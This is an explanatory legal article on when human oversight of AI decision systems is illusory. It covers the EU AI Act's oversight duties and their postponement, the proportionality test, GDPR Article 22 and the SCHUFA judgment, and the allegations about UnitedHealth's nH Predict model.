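# Illusory human oversight of AI and the proportionality test in law

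## What are human oversight and the proportionality test?

Many laws allow a public authority to use an AI system in decisions about people on condition that a human checks the result. Suppose a benefits office uses such a system to look for fraud in its caseload. The system gives one claimant's file a high risk score, and the file goes to an official. She cannot find out what produced the score, and her instructions do not let her reject it. She clicks "confirm", the office stops the payments, and the file now records that a human reviewed the case.

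Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system or reviewing its outputs, with the power to correct, override or stop it. An official who reviews outputs without this power provides what legal scholars call illusory oversight. When a state stops someone's income because of an AI system's profile of them, it limits that person's rights and has to justify doing so. Courts use the proportionality test to examine the justification. Governments defending an AI system often cite human review as a reason why the limit is acceptable, so the strength of their case depends partly on what the reviewer has the power to do.

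Overseers can act at different points in the process. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The benefits official is in the loop, since the payments continue until she clicks. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, like a controller who watches a driverless metro line and can halt a train. The labels describe timing and are a poor guide to influence, since the controller can stop a train but the official has no effective way to stop a decision.

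In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) find both arrangements and two others in the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. In the first of these others, the decision takes effect at once and a human can revise it afterwards. This fits neither label neatly, because the person affected bears the consequences while waiting. In the second, designers build limits into the system so that it hands the decision to a human when it reaches them. The expert group whose guidelines the Commission adopted in the White Paper regarded human oversight as one of several components of control, and thought intensive testing might make up for weaker oversight.

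### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. It divides this duty between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the example, a software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an entry in its online edition of the Act, gives the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Paragraph 2 sets the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures "commensurate" with the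 system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds these measures into the system or identifies them for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 then sets out what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system;
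- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

The official lacks at least (a), (c) and (d) on this list. Point (b) differs from the others because it concerns the overseer's own mind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier rule of EU law that names a cognitive bias. They also note that the clause demands little, because the provider only has to enable awareness of the bias and the Act does not regulate the bias itself. The duty falls on the provider, although any over-reliance would occur in the deployer's office.

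Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For the benefits official, authority matters most, because a software company can put a reject button on her screen but only her employer can allow her to press it. A system might therefore have every feature that Article 14 requires and still be overseen by someone who cannot use them.

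The Act gives deployers wide latitude in organising human oversight. Article 26(3) preserves their freedom to organise their own resources, and Griesel and Matschak found that the provisional 2024 text did not specify how many qualified people a deployer needs or whether it may outsource the task. The European Parliament had wanted deployers to ensure that overseers had the resources for effective supervision, but this requirement was dropped during negotiations. Griesel and Matschak also point out that deployers depend on the provider's preparatory work, since a measure that the provider omits or designs badly limits what any overseer can do later. They doubt that such flexible rules suit high-risk uses.

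Neither article requires a human in the loop in every case, though Article 14(5) requires two people to verify matches from certain biometric identification systems. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) reads the rules as requiring a human who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, finds support in the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under that draft, placing a person between the system and the decision does not take the system out of the high-risk class if the person cannot in fact overturn the output.

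None of these oversight duties applies yet. They had been due on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that deadline and postponed them, on the ground that technical standards and national supervisory frameworks were running late. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

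| Type of high-risk system | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems under Annex III (specified uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and other areas) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI embedded in products under the EU safety legislation in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so the December 2027 date would probably apply to the official's fraud software if it were new.

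The AI Act applies to a high-risk system that reached the market before the Act's duties took effect only if the system's design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A benefits office that installed its software in 2025 could therefore run it unchanged for years without having to meet Article 14. In the meantime, the office is still subject to other law, including Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made without legally sufficient human involvement. The proportionality test also applies, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

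### The four steps of the proportionality test

A city library loses several hundred books a year to theft, and the city council orders guards to search every visitor's bag at the exit. The searches limit the visitors' right to private life. A court reviewing the order assesses it in four steps and strikes it down if it fails any of them.

The court first asks whether the measure has a *legitimate aim*, and most measures do. Protecting public property qualifies, but if the council's real purpose turned out to be scaring homeless visitors away, the measure would fail at this stage.

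The next step is *suitability*. A measure is suitable, or "appropriate" as EU courts also say, if it can contribute to its aim. Searching bags at the exit is suitable because it will turn up some stolen books. A few thieves will hide books under their coats, but the measure need not solve the whole problem. Searching bags at the entrance would fail, since nobody arriving has yet taken a book.

At the stage of *necessity*, the court asks whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as well. The library could put magnetic tags in its books and an alarm at the door. If tags would prevent as many thefts at a comparable cost, the council has no need to look into anyone's bag, and the order fails. The order passes this stage if tags would prevent only half as many. In real cases, much of the argument is about whether the milder measure works as well, because the state can nearly always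 claim that it works a little worse.

*Balancing*, or proportionality in the strict sense, is the last step. Even if the searches work and nothing milder works as well, the court still weighs the gain from the measure against the harm to the right. Here it compares saving a few hundred books with making tens of thousands of people show their medicines and letters to a stranger. The court may find that the harm is too great, in which case the measure fails.

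A safeguard is a rule or procedure that limits the harm a measure can do to rights. Suppose the council adds that guards may look only for library books, may not read papers, and must call a supervisor whenever a visitor objects. These rules matter mainly at two steps of the test. In balancing, they reduce the harm that the court weighs. Under necessity, they let the court compare the search with a milder version that includes the safeguards. If the milder version catches as many thieves, the search without safeguards fails. At both steps, the supervisor helps the council's case only to the extent that he comes when the guard calls and can end the search. Human oversight of an AI system has the same role in the test as the supervisor.

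### Where the test comes from and whom it binds

In EU law, the main source of the proportionality test is Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (Araujo, Carmo and colleagues, 2025), any limit on a Charter right must have a legal justification, respect the essential content of the right and be proportionate. It must also be necessary to serve a legitimate interest of the Union or to protect the rights of others. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence, allows a public authority to interfere only in accordance with the law and where necessary in a democratic society for one of several aims, including public safety, economic well-being and the prevention of crime.

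Neither text sets out four numbered steps. Judges developed them and do not all apply them in the same way. The European Court of Human Rights often treats necessity and balancing together, asking whether an interference answers a pressing social need and strikes a fair balance. Courts have also based the test on national constitutions. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived it from the Basic Law, and Canada's Supreme Court built its version on section 1 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms in *R v Oakes* (1986).

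These texts bind public bodies. The EU Charter applies to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law (Article 51). The Convention binds the states that have joined it, and a national constitution binds that country's legislature and administration. The test therefore applies mainly to the legislators who permit a measure and the authorities who carry it out. In the opening example, parliament must be able to justify the law that lets the office profile claimants, and the office must be able to justify what it does under that law. A private bank or employer does not normally have to pass the test itself. Statutes such as the GDPR and the AI Act regulate its conduct instead, and those statutes must respect fundamental rights.

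A court can apply the test to legislation as well as to a single decision. According to Araujo and colleagues, the Hague District Court held in 2020 that the Dutch law behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated Article 8(2) of the Convention.

Legislators write laws knowing that this review may come. The Digital Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In recital 14, the European Parliament and Council concede that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They defend the interference in the Charter's terms, saying that it pursues objectives of general interest, is closely tailored, leaves the essence of both freedoms intact, and is proportionate. The recital explains the tailoring in some detail (the ban on intimate images, for instance, covers only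 realistic depictions of identifiable people) but simply asserts the final balance, so a court would have to do that weighing itself.

### Other legal meanings of "proportionate"

In the law of war, proportionality is a separate rule that forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. EU legislation also uses the word for the burden on businesses. In recital 6 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cite a "need for proportionality" to argue for lighter duties, in the interest of companies that have just outgrown the category of small and medium-sized enterprises and still struggle with paperwork.

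Article 14(3) determines how much oversight an AI system needs by requiring it to be "commensurate" with the risk. This requirement is easier to confuse with the constitutional test, since both concern AI systems and people's rights. Griesel and Matschak connect the article's flexibility with the principle of proportionality, which lets the law demand more where the threat to fundamental rights is greater. They add that there is little room for light measures, because the article covers only systems already classed as high-risk.

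Under the constitutional test, a court examines the limit on the right, which in the opening example is the profiling of benefit claimants and the loss of their payments. Even if the software company supplied oversight tools fully commensurate with the risk, a court could strike the scheme down because random checks would find as much fraud, or because the harm to claimants outweighs the money recovered. Article 14 does not apply yet, so this reading is based on the wording of the two rules, not on case law.

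## When do legal scholars call human oversight illusory?

Legal scholars use "illusory oversight" descriptively. It is not a settled legal term, and neither the AI Act nor the GDPR defines it. A judge who thinks the benefits official's click was meaningless would have to express this differently, for instance by ruling that the office's decision was solely automated. Several authors have described the problem in their own terms, which differ slightly in meaning.

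Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, warns that human oversight of automated decisions in courts and public administration could become an "empty procedural shell". She recognizes that human checks appeal to lawyers because they are easy to add to a procedure and anyone can see that they took place. But she worries that people will come to value these checks for their own sake and cite them to justify automation, even where they do nothing to protect fundamental rights.

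In *Iluzja kontroli* (Polish for "illusion of control"), Kaczmarczyk (2026) uses the phrase for arrangements in which a human is formally present but cannot really intervene. She calls such a person a rubber stamp, someone who decides only on paper.

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask whether the humans whom EU law inserts into automated processes contribute anything beyond their presence as "warm bodies", a term they credit to Crootof and colleagues. They also ask why lawmakers trust human involvement so readily, and suggest that people's flaws are at least familiar, while machines seem unpredictable.

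The term "humanwashing" comes from outside law. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) wrote *Humanwashing* for researchers who study how people and AI systems work together. They model the word on "greenwashing" and use it to describe language that presents a system in the best possible light by mentioning a "human in the loop", without disclosing the system's drawbacks. They suspect humanwashing wherever the human has no evident effect on the decisions.

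"Humanwashing" refers to what vendors and commentators say, and Koulu's "empty shell" refers largely to how people use a procedure in argument. Kaczmarczyk's "illusion of control" refers to the reviewer's own position. Kaczmarczyk's usage is the most practical for a court, because a judge can establish as a fact whether a reviewer was able to reject a result, whatever anyone claimed.

### Lack of authority

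A reviewer lacks authority if she cannot change the outcome, however well she understands the case. Most simply, she may have no power to override the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also describes "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but make no relevant difference, such as a stop button that malfunctions or actions that others in the workplace disregard by default. The benefits official would have a pseudo-option if her screen had a "reject" button but the office stopped the payments even when she pressed it.

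An employer can also let staff override the system but deter them from doing so, for example by punishing those who disagree with it or by setting targets they can meet only by agreeing with it. Plaintiffs in the United States accuse the health insurer UnitedHealth of doing both.

The dispute concerns nH Predict, a model from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. UnitedHealth uses it for patients on Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of the federal health insurance for older people. According to the plaintiffs' account in ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023), the model compares a patient's age, diagnosis, physical abilities and living arrangements with 6 million patient records to predict what care she will need and when she can go home.

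In the *Amended Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that the company set targets to keep stays in skilled nursing facilities within 1% of the length the model projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. They base the allegation about the target on an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting this goal for clinical employees.

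On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If such a target applied to each stay, an employee who thought a patient needed another week could not approve it without missing her target. If it applied to her average, she could approve the week only by shortening other patients' stays. In both cases the model would in effect set the length of stay, even though the employee would formally keep the power to disagree.

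A spokesperson for Optum, part of UnitedHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that staff do not use nH Predict to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson described the tool as a guide that helps the company tell providers, families and caregivers what care a patient may need, and said coverage decisions follow the criteria of the federal agency that runs Medicare and the terms of the patient's plan. If that is right, nH Predict is not an example of illusory oversight, because the people who decide on coverage apply other criteria.

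No court has decided which account is true. Arnall Golden Gregory's law firm note, *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, reports that the suit can proceed on claims under state law. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, including material on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' judgment. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) points out that this order does not decide the merits. The parties were still gathering evidence on 1 September, when a magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

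The plaintiffs also allege that the model has a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Proving the error rate would show that the model is bad, but not that the staff lacked authority. Only the allegations about the 1% target and the dismissals concern the staff's authority. The case can illustrate how a reviewer might lose her authority, but it cannot show how a court would apply the proportionality test, because UnitedHealth is a private company facing claims such as breach of contract.

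Milder pressures can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues consider a rule that overseers must file a report whenever they override the system. The rule may make overseers more careful, but it may also lead them to accept a result they doubt, because agreeing requires no explanation and they fear they could not justify an override.

### Lack of understanding

A reviewer may have full authority over an AI system's recommendation but no basis for judging it. Kaczmarczyk's main example is a credit analyst who formally verifies a scoring model's recommendation before the bank grants or refuses a loan. Many such models are too complex for the analyst to interpret. Financial institutions also often withhold details of how the models work as trade secrets, so the analyst may know little more about the reasons for a score than the customer does. Kaczmarczyk describes a wider imbalance in knowledge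 between those who build AI systems and those who use them. Overseers often do not know a model's limitations or its training data.

An explanation of the output does not solve the problem if the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. Suppose the benefits official learns that the claimant's high score is due to an undeclared bank account. She now understands the output, but if she cannot open the bank records or telephone the claimant, she cannot find out that the account belongs to the claimant's mother. Kaczmarczyk therefore includes access to data, as well as explanations, among a reviewer's needs.

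The reviewer also needs enough expertise to judge what she sees. Sterz and colleagues expect a physician with long experience of diagnosing a disease to be better at noticing a system's wrong diagnoses than one with little experience. Some risks call for social or cultural knowledge. In their view, an overseer may be unsure about much of what a system does, provided she knows enough to recognise a risk and deal with it.

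Schwemer and Koivisto object on Verfassungsblog that the tasks listed in Article 14 of the AI Act require almost superhuman abilities of the overseer. They fear that oversight will become hollow where people oversee systems they neither fully understand nor control.

An overseer's understanding can also come too much from the system itself. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe a clinician overseeing an AI system that warns when intensive care patients are deteriorating. After long use, she has learned to see danger the way the system presents it. She can still override an alert, but her judgment in doing so depends partly on the system she is checking. They argue that effective oversight requires an assessment that is at least partly independent, and that prolonged reliance erodes this independence.

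### Lack of time and motivation

Time pressure can deprive an overseer of both authority and understanding. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn what is wrong. If she has only a fraction of a second to override the system, she may not manage to press the button.

Kaczmarczyk says that credit analysts, too, work under time pressure and organisational constraints that encourage them to accept the model's recommendation. She draws on existing research and reports no observations of analysts at work, so she explains how their review could become a formality but does not measure how often it does.

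Slowness may be useful. Koulu cites the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who argues that the apparent inefficiencies of court procedure create pauses in which a decision-maker can exercise discretion. A workflow without pauses could leave the decision-maker no chance to reconsider.

Reviewers may also have enough time to check a system but not use it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. When a system works well for months, it is rational for its overseer to attend to other tasks, and she may get into the habit of not checking. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". It is one route to automation bias, which researchers have documented in many experiments.

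Other reviewers have a reason to prefer the result they are supposed to question. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who uses an AI system to rank applicants and must also guard against unfair rankings. If the manager can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting candidates who look weaker on paper, this duty conflicts with the task of inviting only the best.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

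Sterz and colleagues, whose fields include psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, bring these defects together in a definition of effective oversight. They begin with its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk, as Article 14(2) of the AI Act also provides. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action open to her would avert it, she knows about the risk and the action, she is able to carry the action out, and she wants to. This gives them four conditions, and they regard an overseer as effective if and only if she meets all of them:

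- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: she intends to reduce the risks, while giving suitable weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users.

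If the benefits official is alert, has plenty of time and does not want any innocent claimant to lose money, she meets the conditions of self-control and fitting intentions. But she lacks causal power, because her instructions do not let her reject a score, and epistemic access, because she cannot find out what produced it. Replacing her with somebody more conscientious would not fix either problem.

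Suppose the office then allows her to reject scores. She has causal power but would have to guess which ones are wrong. The office next gives her the claimants' records, the reasons for each score and proper training, so she meets all four conditions. A year later it assigns her 300 files a day. She has 90 seconds for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which is too little to read the records, so she loses epistemic access again. If the office also starts paying her a bonus for every claimant whose payments she stops, it puts her intentions at risk. Her review is now nearly worthless, even though she can still reject scores.

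Penalties for disagreeing are harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that employees faced dismissal for departing from a projection, but an employee in that position might still be able to depart from it once. Under a strict reading of the definition, she would have causal power, and the threat would distort her intentions. A lawyer would more naturally say that she lacks authority, the term used in Article 26(2) of the AI Act. She is not an effective overseer either way, but the label affects the remedy, because training and encouragement will not help someone whose employer punishes her for using what she has learned.

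The definition is also wider than illusory oversight. Sterz and colleagues mention a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His oversight is ineffective because his intentions do not fit the role, but his power to override the system is real.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so they sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An official who had neither the power nor the knowledge to prevent a wrong decision would therefore not be morally responsible for it, even if her employer blamed her. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying this notion of responsibility in law, where definitions vary between fields and countries.

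They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that recommends university applicants, it may be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the fault to the provider. They leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. A judge could use the four conditions to decide which facts to look for, but would have to find the threshold elsewhere.

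### A human in the loop who provides no oversight

Baum and Laux argue that a human who must approve every decision is not necessarily overseeing the system. They classify human involvement by its causal role. A person in the loop has a *constitutive* role, which they compare to a gate, because the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. A person on the loop has a *corrective* role, since the system produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them, like someone operating a switch.

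Legal scholars point to an easily missed difference between two neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, a computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If the human falls asleep, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Whether someone is a gate depends only on what happens if she does nothing. Her click is necessary even if she makes it without looking or has no other button to press. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene where necessary, so that the risks from AI fall substantially. The benefits official is a gate but provides no oversight, because she cannot intervene. The controller of the driverless metro may oversee the line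 very well, although the controller is not necessary for any train's journey.

Baum and Laux make the stronger claim that oversight is always a corrective role. In their view, a person who both approves decisions and guards against the system's errors has two roles, which can conflict. Approving decisions makes her familiar with the process, but she may lose her critical distance because she runs the process she is supposed to watch from outside.

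Lawyers need not accept this classification. Baum and Laux propose it without claiming to interpret the AI Act's own terms. An official who studies each file and can reject any score oversees the system in the ordinary sense, even though no payment stops without her involvement. The weaker claim, that a compulsory click is no evidence that an official can refuse, does not depend on the classification.

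Timing also matters, because a person can change a particular decision only by stepping in before it takes effect. Someone who reads the system's logs every week can have its settings corrected, which may help future claimants, but that is too late for anyone whose payments have already stopped. Baum and Laux call this kind of review asynchronous involvement.

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the language of loops. They find a genuine loop in robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. But when colleagues keep someone "in the loop", she only receives information, and nobody normally expects her to act on it. A vendor can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a human has control when she only sees the results. Baum and Laux keep the phrase and define it precisely, but they agree that its usual form is vague about what the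 human can do.

### What oversight policies require

Legislators could prevent illusory oversight by specifying what the human must be able to do. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed how policies around the world describe the human's role. He drew on recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, academic literature, and news reports. He also collected material on two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States: scores that criminal courts use in release and sentencing decisions, and a tool that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate.

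This produced 41 documents that set rules or gave guidance on human oversight. Green read each one for the principle it emphasised most, without fixing his categories in advance, and arrived at three approaches:

| Central principle | Laws and bills | Official guidance | Documents on the two US tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Preserve human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
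| Require "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The figures describe only Green's collection, not the world's laws as a whole. He did not draw a random sample, and he chose the two American tools because they were controversial. He also wrote while the AI Act was still a proposal. Even so, it is striking that only 2 of the 23 laws and bills required human input to be meaningful.

Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known restriction on solely automated decisions. Read literally, such restrictions stop applying as soon as any human takes part, so an agency has an incentive to add a person who simply approves the algorithm's output. Policies that stress discretion go further by explicitly allowing people to depart from the algorithm. The Allegheny County authorities, for example, emphasise that supervisors have full discretion over which calls to pursue.

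The seven documents that require meaningful input come closest to ruling out illusory oversight. Green identifies three elements in them. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, they must understand how it works, and they must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's advice. Kaczmarczyk's similar test for meaningful control requires competence, information and a real possibility of changing or rejecting the result. But none of the seven documents defines "meaningful" or gives a standard for deciding whether a particular form of review qualifies.

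One of the two flaws Green finds in the oversight policies is that they lack empirical support. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight expected of them. He thinks the problem extends well beyond rubber-stamping, because even people who are free to override an algorithm and receive explanations of its output tend to use that freedom poorly.

The other flaw is that the policies make defective algorithms look acceptable and help agency leaders and vendors shift blame to frontline staff. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that judges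 have no reason to use the score if they may do so only where it makes no difference. To improve sentencing, it has to influence some sentences, and the court's concerns about its accuracy and fairness then apply. He applies the same reasoning to agencies that cite frequent human overrides as a safeguard, arguing that an agency that expects its staff to correct an algorithm that often should improve it or stop using it.

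Some scholars are less pessimistic. Kaczmarczyk blames poor implementation and vague standards, and thinks human review can work if lawmakers specify what it requires. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's mistakes. On Kaczmarczyk's view, the benefits office could make its review real by giving the official authority, information and training. Green would require the office to show, before adopting the algorithm, that officials with all three actually correct the system's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor has also addressed the subject in its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

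## When does a human's review count in law?

In the EU, a claimant who thinks the benefits official's click was meaningless can argue that the office's decision was solely automated. If a court agrees, the office must meet conditions under Article 22 of the GDPR that would not apply if the official's review counted as human involvement.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this rule in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency in the case. The judgment sets out three conditions: a decision, reliance solely on automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects. Stopping someone's benefits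 is plainly a decision with legal effects, so the claimant's case depends on the word "solely".

Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Under Article 22(2), an organisation may take a solely automated decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need such a law. According to the CJEU, that law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and challenge the decision. Article 22(3) expressly grants these rights only for decisions based on contract or consent, but the Court relied on recital 71 to require them in national laws too.

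Human review before a decision can take that decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. After a lawful automated decision, the person affected can demand human review as a safeguard. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the review has to be meaningful in both cases.

These rules determine whether a review counts. Whether a scheme is proportionate is a separate question, and the answers can differ. A court might well find fully automated fines for unpaid road tolls proportionate if Parliament authorised them. A scheme in which diligent officials read every claimant's bank statements would fall outside Article 22 but could still fail the proportionality test. However, if an automated decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, without the person's explicit consent, Article 22(4) requires a basis in law that is "proportionate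 to the aim pursued". An office that profiles disability claimants could have to meet this requirement.

### The incentive to add a reviewer

An organisation whose decisions fall under Article 22 must qualify for one of the three exceptions and provide the safeguards. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a human is involved enough to count in law, these duties no longer apply. For the benefits office, paying an official to click "confirm" may be much easier than persuading parliament to pass a law. Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called the resulting practice "quasi-automation" in 2019, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

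Levitina points out that such a practice is hard to detect. An organisation that considers itself outside Article 22 may not tell people that it uses an automated system, and people who do not know about it have no reason to complain. She sees a risk of "compliance washing", where organisations put formal compliance ahead of protecting people. If the benefits office writes only that "an official reviewed your case", the claimant may never learn that she had a risk score.

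### What regulators require of the reviewer

European regulators rejected the literal reading of "solely" in 2017. A working party of national data protection authorities issued guidelines under which a decision remains solely automated unless a human intervenes meaningfully. As Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, and Levitina report, the guidelines set three criteria:

- *Authority*: the reviewer can change the decision.
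- *Competence*: the reviewer is able to judge whether the decision should change.
- *Relevant data*: the reviewer considers all the relevant information, not just the system's output.

The benefits official does not meet the authority criterion because her office does not let her reject scores. Even if it did, she would fail the criterion on relevant data because she has 300 files a day. The criteria leave out motivation, so an official who earns a bonus for every stopped payment might meet all three, although Sterz and colleagues would not regard her as an effective overseer.

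According to Palmiotto, national courts and authorities also examine the organisation around the reviewer, including reporting lines, chains of approval, internal policies and whether staff training is effective. They look at how people use a system in each case, so the same software can produce automated decisions in one office and human decisions in another. Palmiotto calls the threshold of "meaningful" intervention the most contested point in the case law on Article 22.

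The guidelines do not bind courts, and the GDPR does not define meaningful intervention. Levitina adds that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for the human part of a decision. She proposes that organisations assess their reviewers as well as their software in the impact assessments that the GDPR requires.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts from that group's past behaviour whether they will repay a loan. It passes the score to banks and other business partners but does not lend money itself.

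A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that its partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

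The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

SCHUFA's argument was plausible. Nothing in the case suggests that a bank had to follow the score, and SCHUFA did not itself grant or refuse the loan. On this view, the score was only preparation for the bank's decision, and a bank employee could have lent OQ the money despite the score.

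The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, so the score itself was the decision. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, so the condition of sole automation was met and the Court did not have to examine what the bank's staff did. On the score's effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. A score that plays such a "determining role" affects the person significantly, so Article 22 applied to SCHUFA.

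On this reasoning, the bank employee's formal freedom was not decisive because the decision that counted came before she opened the file. The Court also had a practical reason to look at the earlier stage. If only the bank's refusal were a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information due to people subject to automated decisions. The bank might owe OQ that information but generally could not supply it, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court thought this would leave a gap in legal protection and create a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

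The judgment did not ban credit scoring. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether a German exemption permits the practice. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores, not their creation.

The CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores resembles the banks in the case. A bank that interviews those applicants and lends to 40 of them probably does not, but many lenders will fall between the two. A high rate of agreement with the score is also ambiguous evidence, because if the score is accurate, careful loan officers who study each application for themselves will often reach the same result.

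Palmiotto regards SCHUFA as a clear-cut case because, she says, the evidence showed that the bank's staff had no discretion. She expects the idea of a "determining role" to be harder to apply in other cases. Her description goes slightly further than the judgment, which records how often low scores led to refusals but not how bank employees made those decisions.

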